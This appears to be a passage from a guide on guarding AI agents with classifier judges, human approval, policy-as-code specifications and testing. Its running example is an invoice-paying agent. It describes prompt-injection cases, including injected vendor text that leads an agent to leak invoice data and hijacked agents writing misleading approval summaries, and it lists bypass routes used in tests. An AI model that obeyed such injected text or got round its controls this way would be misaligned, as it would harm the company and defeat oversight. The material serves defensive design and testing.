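Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more encouraging test results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks, which included a set that Anthropic never had access to.

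In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the classifier blocked the attacks, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks, and the testers had tuned the attacks to an older model. In August 2026 an outside researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode.

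### When a judge is enough

A judge is enough on its own when a missed problem would do little harm or be easy to reverse, and outsiders would gain little by fooling the judge. The invoice agent could use one to flag oddly worded bills for a clerk to review. If the judge missed one, the company would be no worse off than without a judge, as long as the other checks still apply.

Auto mode suits a similar position. In Anthropic's own tests, it caught more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At launch, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments.

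If one miss by the judge could cause serious or permanent harm, the agent also needs an enforced limit, such as a blocked network connection. Auto mode now has "hard denies", categories such as leaking data that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. These remove the problem of mistaken consent but, unlike a blocked connection, they work only if the classifier recognises the leak.

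Rules 1 and 2 need no judge. For Rule 3, the judge should check only emails that have already passed the recipient list, which limits where a missed leak can go. Most of the agent's emails probably confirm a payment or ask for a missing order number. The company can use fixed templates for these, with software filling in the numbers from company records. Then only free text needs a judge, and the company can set a low threshold because fewer emails are at risk of a false block.

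For Rule 4, the judge should be able to add a hold but never remove one. A payment with no matching contract or purchase order goes to a person, even if the judge classifies it as routine with high confidence. The judge should look for commitments that the written rule can't detect, such as an email in which the agent agrees to another year of service.

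## Approval by a person

When the guardrail holds the payment for the lapsing subscription, someone has to decide whether the company wants another year. No vendor list or ledger contains the answer, so Rule 4 depends on a person's approval. But approval works only if the person is attentive, and tests in 2026 found that people often aren't.

### From the hold to the answer

The agent proposes to pay $1,188 to the document-signing vendor. The policy engine finds no contract or purchase order that covers the bill, so it returns `escalate`. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has inferred that the renewal is part of its job has no reason to ask for approval. The agent may add its own approval requests, but it must not be able to cancel those created by the policy engine's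 rules.

The harness saves the exact call and continues with the other invoices. It sends the request to someone authorized to commit the company to a contract, such as the head of the department that uses the subscription. The clerk who started the task probably lacks that authority, so the clerk's approval should not be enough.

The approver's answer has to arrive through a channel the agent can't write to. If managers approve by email, an agent that can send email might be able to forge a reply. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* describes an emerging model in which agents must stop and get a person's cryptographic signature before a financial transfer or other high-risk operation. An auditor can later verify who signed.

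An approval should cover one run of the saved call and expire within a day or so. After approval, the harness should run that saved call and not let the model propose the payment again. The harness also has to repeat the checks for Rules 1 and 2 just before paying, because the manager's approval of a contract doesn't exempt the payment from the daily limit.

If nobody answers, the payment stays blocked. The harness can pass the request to a named deputy after, say, four working hours, and should refuse the payment at a stated deadline. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could get paid by sending an invoice during a holiday. Blocking the payment may let a subscription the company needs lapse, so the harness should send the request as soon as the bill arrives.

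A refusal can also be ambiguous. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests. They recommend letting people say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the manager refuses the annual renewal without saying which, the agent may come back with a monthly plan.

### Two requests for the same renewal

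A poor request could look like this:

```
invoice-agent wants to use submit_payment
vendor=2093  amount=1188.00  ref=INV-7719

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

The approval prompt is accurate, but the manager can't tell from it that clicking "Allow" accepts a contract. Clicking "Always allow" could also allow next year's renewal. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

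A good request shows the effect, the recipient, the amount and the reason for asking:

```
Accept a new one-year contract?

Effect      Renews the document-signing service until
            11 December 2027. No refund after payment.
Recipient   Vendor 2093, approved account ending 5521
Amount      $1,188, once
Why you     Rule 4. No current contract or purchase order
            covers this bill. The old contract ends on
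            11 December 2026.
Task        "Process today's invoices", started by clerk-117
Evidence    [Invoice]  [Old contract]  [Purchase order search]
No answer   Refused at 17:00 on 10 December; service then lapses

[Approve once]   [Refuse this payment]   [Do not renew at all]
```

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such details help. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor summary totals only. Injected text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the file's contents are not, and a conventional prompt doesn't show them.

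The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
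| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to four points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, they approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the rearranged version.

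### Keeping the agent out of the summary

A well-designed request can still mislead if the agent writes it. The agent might unknowingly repeat a misleading claim from the invoice, such as that the renewal is "a routine continuation, already agreed with finance". A hijacked agent could write whatever is most likely to get approval. The manager would then be relying on the attacker's description of the payment.

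The harness should therefore fill in every field itself. It can copy the amount from the saved call, the recipient from the vendor record and the contract dates from the purchasing system. Hossain and colleagues build their summaries from a trusted record of tool calls, never from the agent's account of them. If the manager needs to read the vendor's own wording, the request should quote it and name the vendor. When the harness can't find a fact, the request should show "contract terms not found", since a reviewer may not notice a missing line.

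Software can also get a summary wrong. In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for their summaries missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. They warn that a confident but mistaken summary could encourage the uncritical approval it is meant to prevent. To address this, they link each statement to its evidence, but they have not yet tested whether reviewers catch wrong summaries.

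Reviewers may also ignore evidence on the screen. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project stores under that name. The log just above the prompt showed the script sending data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved the command. So the most important fact, such as "accept a new one-year contract", belongs in the question itself.

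### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic published the largest controlled test of approval in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

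The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

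If a person had also reviewed every command that the classifier allowed in this test, the total blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have approved so many, would produce this pattern. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

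Anthropic also has data from ordinary use, in which users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users' settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports involving agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

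Anthropic then compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto, interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, as Anthropic advises. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, even if manual approval makes that work safer. The sample also came only from accounts that share data with Anthropic, and a model graded the severity of the harm.

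The testers in the experiment were not protecting their own code, and a manager spending a department's budget may read more carefully. The commands concerned coding, so the results may not apply to contracts. Anthropic's account of the experiment also leaves out how many harmless commands either side blocked, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points would probably not disappear in a fairer test of coding prompts.

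Three other tests found people considerably more careful:

| Test | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share of those that they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers, coding | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, volunteers, office tasks | 50% | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the screen |
| scalex.dev, game players, coding | About 34% | About 66% |
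| Yan, people outside the software industry, everyday tasks | 39% | 59.6% |

The last row comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In that study, 34 of the 113 participants had to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task.

The difference is most likely because bad requests were common in these three tests and rare in Anthropic's, although the tasks and the people also differed. Bad requests will be rare for the invoice agent too, but its manager may get only a few requests a day, about real money, and none of the four tests resembles that.

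### Fewer approvals, chosen by harm

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partner agencies want people to approve high-impact actions before agents take them. Some security practitioners want to rely less on approval. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa of Google Cloud, who told a conference in March that human review in many defence processes is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack".

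The two sides are less opposed than they sound. deSousa was talking about stopping intruders, who can break in within seconds, whereas a subscription renewal can usually wait a few hours. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where an error would have serious consequences, not for every action. Asking only about those actions would meet the agencies' request without making people review everything an agent does.

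For the invoice agent, impact and reversibility sort the actions roughly as follows:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm if wrong | Run without asking: looking up a purchase order | Let written rules decide: paying a $300 bill that matches a purchase order |
| Serious harm if wrong | Run, then have someone check: scheduling next week's payments | Ask a person first: accepting a contract or renewal |

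Reversibility alone would not be enough to decide which actions need approval. Cosmic, a software vendor, cites an Anthropic finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. But the share will be much higher for an agent that pays bills, and asking a person to approve each payment would bring back the fatigue.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order for the checks. Software first refuses what the rules forbid, then allows what they clearly permit, and sends the rest to a person. Suppose the agent proposes 200 payments in a day, of which 194 match a purchase order, three break Rule 1 or 2, and three have no contract behind them. The manager is asked to approve only the last three. Software should refuse a payment to an unlisted account without asking the manager, because asking would give a fraudster a second chance to get it approved.

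Messages to other people often need approval, because nobody can reliably take back a sent email. An engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages on its own. The invoice agent can send its templated payment notices without approval, but a person should approve any email that agrees to new terms before the agent sends it.

Small renewals are a harder case because Rule 4 covers even a $40 renewal, and a manager who gets dozens of approval requests will soon stop reading them. The company could decide once a year which subscriptions to keep and record each with a maximum price and an end date. That record would serve as a valid purchase order, so renewals within those limits would not need a manager's approval under the written rule. Software should not create such exceptions from past approvals, since Salerno and colleagues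 warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

Yan's study shows why somebody has to make these decisions in advance. One group of 35 participants could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busy, even though it feels cautious.

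Cutting the number of requests doesn't guarantee better answers either. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. The participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause fatigue, so the study can't show how much a shorter list would help over a working day.

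Another way to ask less often is to have people approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single permission requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, though many rejections may just mean the user wanted the work done differently. A manager could approve the day's payment list each morning, with unusual bills at the top. The harness would still have to check each payment against the approved list, because the agent may later read something that changes what it does.

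### A second person

Companies have long required two people to approve their riskiest payments, and they can do the same for an agent's actions. If each reviewer approves 24% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve about 6%. In practice, mistakes overlap. In Anthropic's experiment, people blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

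Two reviewers who read the same misleading summary will probably make the same mistake, and a second reviewer who knows the first has approved may not look closely. The second reviewer should work from a different source, such as the original contract, and decide before learning what the first decided. Neither reviewer should be the person who started the task.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Several agents built on the same model and reading the same invoice could all be misled by the same injected text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

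A second approval also doubles the interruptions, so the company should reserve it for very few actions. One person is probably enough for a $1,188 renewal. Two people should approve a change to a bank account on the approved vendor list, because the agent can then pay the new account under Rule 1 without asking anyone.

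## Writing a guardrail specification

A guardrail specification settles odd cases in advance, because a payment service applying the rule "pay no vendor more than $20,000 in a day" can't ask a colleague about them as a clerk could. It records those decisions, including the condition that the software checks, the source of each fact and what happens when the check fails.

Researchers often test agents without specifying the rules the agents must follow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety rules. Another 19 gave it only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Only seven contained rules exact enough for someone to prove a violation.

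Exact rules are often easy to enforce. Hong and colleagues examined policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 applicable requirements. All but five of these needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a customer owns a ticket before cancelling it. Language models drafted the medical policy for the study, so it may not match what a hospital would require.

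### From a risk to a rule

OpenAI defines three measures of what an agent could do. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, connect to or do, and everywhere it can send data. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

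A company can use them to get from a risk to a rule in five steps:

1. List the reachable surface. The invoice agent can read the invoice mailbox, vendor records and purchase orders. It can also send email and submit payments.
2. Trace each path from text that an outsider can write to an effect that would be costly, illegal or hard to undo.
3. Find the maximum completed effect on each path.
4. Choose the control that bounds that effect, preferably in the system where the effect happens.
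5. Write the rule and work out the blast radius that remains. If it is still too large, return to step 4.

For the invoice agent, steps 2 to 4 produce this table:

| What the outsider writes | What the agent does | Maximum completed effect with no rule | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice with a changed account number | Pays the new account | A stranger empties the company's bank account | List of approved accounts (Rule 1) |
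| Inflated bills from an approved vendor | Pays them all | The vendor empties the bank account | Daily cap at the payment service (Rule 2) |
| An invoice with hidden instructions | Copies private mail into an email | Everything the agent can read leaves the company | List of permitted recipients, then a judge (Rule 3) |
| A renewal notice | Pays it | The company is bound to a contract it never chose | Hold for a person (Rule 4) |

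A company with a tool registry already has most of the list for step 1. In *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, Aurelius and Vitruvius recommend that each entry include the tool's owner, risk rating, type of data, approved uses and permitted agents. They also argue that business owners, not developers, must decide what an agent may do alone, because agents otherwise default to full autonomy. So the builder can explain where software could enforce a spending cap, but the finance director should choose the amount, here $20,000.

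A cap that resets automatically limits what an agent can do in each period, but the total effect also depends on how often someone checks its work. Suppose the invoice agent has an overall limit of $100,000 a day, and a clerk compares payments with purchase orders only on Monday mornings, before the agent starts work. The maximum completed effect is then $700,000. Checking every morning reduces it to $100,000 with the same cap.

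### The choices hidden in Rule 2

| Question | What can happen if nobody decides | This company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| When does a day start? | A server on UTC starts a new day at 7 p.m. in New York, so a vendor can get $20,000 at 6:55 and again at 7:05 | Midnight in New York |
| What about other currencies? | A bill for €18,000 is $19,800 at one day's rate and $20,160 at another's | Use the finance system's 07:00 rate, never a rate on the invoice |
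| Do refunds lower the total? | A vendor sends a credit note to make room for another payment | No |
| Do payments in progress count? | The agent exceeds the cap while the bank is still processing earlier payments | Yes, from the moment the service reserves the money, even if the payment later fails |
| What is one vendor? | A business with two vendor records gets $40,000 | Records that share a tax number or bank account count as one vendor |
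| What if two requests arrive together? | Both checks find that nothing has been paid | Check and reserve in a single step |
| Can the agent split a bill? | It pays a $35,000 bill as $20,000 today and $15,000 tomorrow | No, it pays the full amount due or nothing |

Several of these decisions have drawbacks. If the bank rejects a $15,000 payment because of a technical fault, the retry has to wait until the next day or get an exception. Counting by calendar day also leaves the gap around midnight. A rolling 24-hour window would close it, but the service might refuse a routine payment because today's batch started five minutes earlier than yesterday's. The total would also fall as old payments dropped out, so Rule 2 would no longer be one of the simple counting rules that software can always analyse in advance. This company accepts the midnight gap and documents it.

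### The full specification

```
RULE 2: DAILY PAYMENT CAP PER VENDOR

Version      1.0, in force from 7 December 2026
Owner        Finance director
Purpose      Limit what one vendor can receive from agents before
             a person checks the payments
Scope        Every payment that a company agent requests.
             Excludes payments that staff make themselves
Trigger      A request that has passed Rules 1 and 4 reaches the
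             payment service
From the     Vendor number, amount, currency, purchase order number
model
Trusted      Amount due: purchasing system
facts        Linked vendors: vendor records
             Exchange rate: finance system, latest 07:00 rate
             Total reserved today: payment service's own ledger
             Date and time: payment service's clock, New York time
Condition    Amount is above zero
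             AND amount equals the amount due
             AND total reserved today + amount in dollars
                 is at most 20,000.00
Verdict      True: reserve the amount and allow, in one step
             False: deny, and give the reason
On failure   Fact missing or system not answering: deny, and
             report "check failed", not "over the cap"
Exceptions   Finance director only, for one purchase order of up
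             to $50,000. Needs the signed order. Ends at midnight
Known gaps   $40,000 to one vendor within minutes, around midnight
             Companies that hide a shared owner count separately
Evidence     One decision record per request: who started the task,
             the values above, rule version, verdict, bank reference
Tests        The ten cases below
```

The decision record is the log entry showing what the agent attempted, which rule the service applied, the verdict and the effect. The test cases belong in the specification because they settle arguments about its wording. In these, each request matches its purchase order unless the table notes otherwise:

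| Already reserved today | Request | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000.00 | Allow |
| Nothing | $20,000.01 | Deny |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | Deny |
| $12,000, which the vendor has refunded | $12,000 | Deny |
| $12,000 to another vendor record with the same tax number | $12,000 | Deny |
| Nothing | Two requests for $12,000 at the same moment | Allow exactly one |
| Nothing | €18,000, at $1.12 to the euro | Deny |
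| Nothing | $20,000 towards a $35,000 order | Deny |
| Nothing, but the vendor received $20,000 at 23:59 yesterday | $20,000 at 00:01 | Allow (known gap) |
| Unknown, because the ledger doesn't answer | $100 | Deny, "check failed" |

The specification lists values supplied by the model separately from trusted facts. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* draws this distinction with a rule for bulk discounts. The customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. The rule requires at least 50 items, so the engine refuses a call that gives 49. Checking that number alone can't establish that the customer ordered 50. For the same reason, Rule 2 compares the amount the model gives with the amount in the purchasing system.

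A policy engine needs only part of the guardrail specification. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for its governance toolkit, gives each rule a name, a condition, an action, a priority, a message and a setting for overriding another rule. It has no field for the source of a fact, the rule's owner or the expiry of an exception. A company using the engine has to keep those in a document under the same version number as the code, or the document and the code will stop matching.

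### What counts as a new contract

Rule 4 requires a person's approval before the agent accepts any new contract or renewal. Almost any purchase legally forms a contract, so an agent that read the rule literally would send every bill to a manager. If it read the rule loosely, it would let through a renewal that resembles last year's bill.

Hong and colleagues suggest replacing a vague rule with an exact one that is a little stricter or weaker. One of their examples is an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software can't reliably judge what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would frustrate a customer who types "I want my money back", so the airline has to decide whether reliable enforcement is worth that frustration.

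An exact version of Rule 4 could be "Hold any payment that does not match an unpaid entry in a contract or purchase order recorded by an authorised person." Each contract record would list the payments it allows, with a due date and an exact or maximum amount for each. The payment service would accept each entry only once.

Matching the bill against unpaid entries doesn't depend on the vendor's description of what the bill is for. Checking whether a contract covers the service period on the bill may seem more natural, but the vendor supplies that period and could label next year's service as this year's.

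Under this version, the $1,188 renewal of the document-signing service matches no entry, so it goes to a manager. A bill for five extra users also goes to a manager, since it increases what the company has agreed to buy. A $40 late fee would go to the manager too, although few people would call it a new contract. If late fees are common, the company can add a small allowance for fees to each contract record.

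The definition covers only commitments that involve a payment. An email in which the agent agrees to another year of service has to be caught by the separate check on outgoing free text. Some contracts renew automatically unless the customer cancels. The agent makes no tool call that a guardrail could stop when this happens, so someone in purchasing has to keep a calendar of cancellation dates.

### Translating a policy into Cedar

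Writing rules this way takes time, and a large company may have hundreds of pages of policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns an agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, Amazon's policy language.

Ordinary software first generates a schema from the tool definitions, listing the tools and values that rules may mention. A language model, the generator, then writes candidate rules. A "hard critic" uses Cedar's tools to check the rules' syntax, compare them with the schema and look for contradictions or rules that have no effect. It returns any errors to the generator for up to three retries. A "soft critic", two further model calls, compares the rules with the original text. Once the rules pass both critics, a policy engine outside the agent's model enforces them.

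Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with simulated medical records. They used an 88-rule policy created by Hong and colleagues, and compared their results with the guardrails that Hong's team had written by hand for 23 of the rules. This comparison understates the coverage of the hand-written guardrails, because Hong's team had judged only 34 of the 88 rules enforceable by code and lacked the medical knowledge needed for ten of those.

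Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. The rules blocked 42 of the 49 adversarial runs in which the hand-written guardrails had been active. In the other seven, the agent never tried to write to a record. The result suggests that the pipeline covered parts of the policy that the hand-written rules had left out, though a model copied some of the extra checks from Hong and colleagues' code.

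The same Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to write anything, although none of the ordinary tasks was designed to provoke a violation. Some of the blocks may be correct, because the policy requires the user to confirm each write, and the two rules that check for confirmation fired 416 times each. But Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, on which a policy that forbade all writing would have scored slightly higher. They did not measure whether the agent could still do its job.

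### What formal verification leaves open

The hard critic can establish that the rules are well formed, refer to real tools and don't contradict one another. AWS sells a service with similar checks, which can detect, for instance, a rule that allows nothing because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. Such checks don't establish that a rule means what the policy means. Cedar keeps no memory between calls, so a model translating Rule 2 might produce this:

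```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SubmitPayment", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 20000 };
```

The rule is valid Cedar and allows some payments and refuses others. But it limits each payment, not the day's total, so the agent could pay one vendor $20,000 five times before the overall cap stopped it.

Mondl and colleagues describe a comparable mistake in a note in their published rules. An earlier rule blocked every urgent order, although the policy allows urgent orders that the user asks for. The rule was well formed, but they replaced it because it contradicted the policy.

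*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) aims to settle what each requirement means before a model writes the policy. The system turns each requirement into a short condition, which a person or another model compares with the original sentence and approves. From the approved conditions, the system calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. Cedar's analysis tool then checks the policy for every possible request. If the policy allows too much or too little, the model gets an example of the error and tries again.

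The system also asks the reviewer whether a list is complete when the document doesn't make this clear. For Rule 1, the wording "Pay only vendors on the approved list" makes it clear, but the system would have to ask if the wording were "The agent may pay approved vendors," because the agent might also be allowed to pay others.

The system produced a policy equivalent to the known correct one in 178 of 200 test cases. When the same model wrote the policy directly, it did so in 132. Of the system's policies, 197 passed all their checks, but 19 of those were still wrong. In all 19, the mistake was in the approved conditions, and in 17 of them those conditions required the policy to allow something it should have refused.

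So about one verified policy in ten was wrong, and the rate could be higher in practice because the test requirements were more explicit than those in real documents. For a rate limit like Rule 2, the check confirms only that the approved condition names a counter and a threshold, so it wouldn't catch a wrong time zone.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) adds a check that needs no knowledge of code. A model translates each finished rule back into English and compares the translation with the original sentence. A person then reviews any rule that the checks flag. The faulty version of Rule 2 might be translated as "the agent may make any payment of up to $20,000", and a finance director could notice that "in a day" is missing. With only four rules, the director should read all the translations, flagged or not.

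Automatic translation would save little work for the invoice agent. Most of the effort in Rule 2 goes into deciding how to handle refunds, linked vendors and midnight, and a model can't get those decisions from a sentence that leaves them out.

### Conflicts, defaults and inherited rules

Two correct rules can conflict, as Rules 1 and 3 do over payments to an approved freelancer. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, whatever their order. Under these principles, freelancers would go unpaid until someone added an exception to Rule 3 letting the bank receive their details. This is inconvenient, but unpaid freelancers will soon report the problem, while a vendor who receives too much may not.

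A single line can reverse Cedar's default, which is to deny any action that no rule permits. The rules that Mondl and colleagues published start with a `permit` for every action, so the agent can use any tool that no `forbid` rule covers.

Other engines resolve conflicts differently. Microsoft's draft allows an action by default when no rule matches, and it offers four ways to choose between competing rules. Suppose the central security team denies payments to unlisted accounts, with priority 10, and the invoice team allows payments under $500, with priority 50. The agent then proposes to pay $300 to an unlisted account:

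| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Any denial wins | Denied |
| Any permission wins | Allowed |
| The highest priority wins (the default) | Allowed |
| The most specific rule wins | Allowed, because the invoice team's rule covers only its own agent |

The setting therefore belongs in the specification along with the rules.

Central teams often write policies that every agent in the company should inherit. Under Microsoft's draft, the engine collects policy files from the folder concerned and the folders above it. A team can't replace a central denial with a rule of the same name, but it can drop all the central rules by writing `inherit: false` in its own file, and the file closest to the agent also sets the default. A team could also try to bypass a central denial by writing a permission with a new name and a higher priority. The engine would check that permission first, although under another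 part of the draft a denial from any source blocks the action. A company using such an engine should test whether the permission or the denial takes effect.

In the Agent Control Specification, a manifest lists its parent files under `extends`, and the harness submits the combined version. A reviewer should read the combined version, because the team's own file may contain only a few of the rules that apply.

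It is safer to keep the central and team policies separate and require both to allow an action. The invoice team could then lower the vendor cap to $5,000 but not raise it above $20,000.

The central team also needs to know when a change loosens its own policy, which is easy to misjudge. In an example from AWS, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited editions. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis tool compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive. The central team could run that comparison on every edit and require the rule's owner to approve any edit that allows more than before.

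## Testing guardrails

The specification for Rule 2 ends with ten test cases, which the builder can probably run in an afternoon. If they all pass, the rule does what the finance director meant in those ten cases. The company still won't know whether every payment goes through the rule, whether a malicious invoice can bypass it, or whether the accounts staff can still pay the company's bills.

All these tests need a copy of the system connected to a test bank, which records payments without moving money. The Anthropic and AISI incidents happened in test environments with a live internet connection, so the tester should first confirm that the copy can't reach the real bank.

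### Is the rule right?

Mistakes in a limit like Rule 2 tend to be at its edges. If the programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most", the service will refuse a payment of exactly $20,000.00. If the software stores dollars as binary fractions, rounding can push a total slightly above the limit. One test should therefore reach the limit through amounts that binary fractions can't store exactly, such as ten payments of $1,999.99 and one of $0.10.

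Two simultaneous requests for $12,000 are harder to test. A correct service makes the second request wait, but a faulty one pays both only if the second request arrives between the first one's check and its reservation, a gap of perhaps a few milliseconds. A single run that pays only one is therefore weak evidence that the service is correct. The tester can run thousands of pairs, or add a one-second pause after the check so that a faulty service fails nearly every time.

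For the midnight cases, the tester sets the payment service's clock and should try dates in both July and December. If a programmer hard-coded New York time as five hours behind UTC, the service's day will start at midnight in winter but at 1 a.m. in summer.

The tester should also break the rule on purpose to check that at least one test fails. The faulty Cedar version of Rule 2, which limited each payment instead of the day's total, passes the tests at $20,000.00 and $20,000.01 but fails when a vendor that has already received $12,000 asks for $12,000 more. If a deliberately broken rule passes all ten cases, the list needs another case that exposes the mistake.

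Automatic analysis can cover sequences of payments that nobody thought to list. Ray shows that, for a class of simple counting rules, software can always check whether any sequence of requests would trigger a refusal. Rule 2 belongs to this class.

This analysis covers only the written rule, and the running service might still apply that rule wrongly. *LEANGUARD* replayed its recorded runs in Lean and reproduced all 7,720 decisions that the live engine had made. The company could do the same with a month of decision records from a trial, and investigate every difference. A replay won't reveal errors in the recorded facts, because it reuses them.

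### Does the rule cover every route?

OpenAI recommends testing plausible ways to bypass a control as well as the intended path, and showing that the control works at the point where an action takes effect. For payments, that means checking the test bank's records rather than relying on what the agent or a dashboard reports.

| Route | What the tester does | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool | Requests a payment to an unlisted account | The payment service refuses |
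| The same tool, without the policy check | Calls it directly from a script | The payment service still refuses |
| The same tool under a new name | Adds it to the agent's tools | The gateway refuses an unknown tool |
| The bank's website | Opens it from inside the sandbox | The connection fails |
| An old credential | Reuses yesterday's | The payment service rejects it |
| A person without authority | Starts the task as an intern who may only view bills | The payment service refuses |
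| A used approval | Submits it a second time | The harness refuses |
| The settings | Tries to raise the cap with the agent's credentials | The payment service refuses |

Every attempt in the table should fail, so a broken test setup would produce a perfect score. For example, if the script's login has expired, the payment service will refuse every attempt, whether or not the guardrail works. The tester should therefore pair each forbidden attempt with a permitted payment and check that the permitted one goes through.

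The tester may not think of every route around a guardrail. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly assessing whether agents can bypass their safeguards. For the invoice agent, the tester could supply a genuine $35,000 bill, say it is urgent, and watch what the agent tries after the refusal.

Next, the tester stops the policy engine while the agent is working. No payment should reach the test bank, and the decision record should show "check failed" as the reason. The tester should also make the engine reply a minute late, return an empty answer, and start with no policies loaded. The payment should be blocked in each case.

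In a harder case, the connection to the bank drops just after the payment service sends a payment. The service should keep the reservation and not retry the payment. When the connection returns, any waiting payments should go through the checks again before the service sends them.

### Does it hold under attack?

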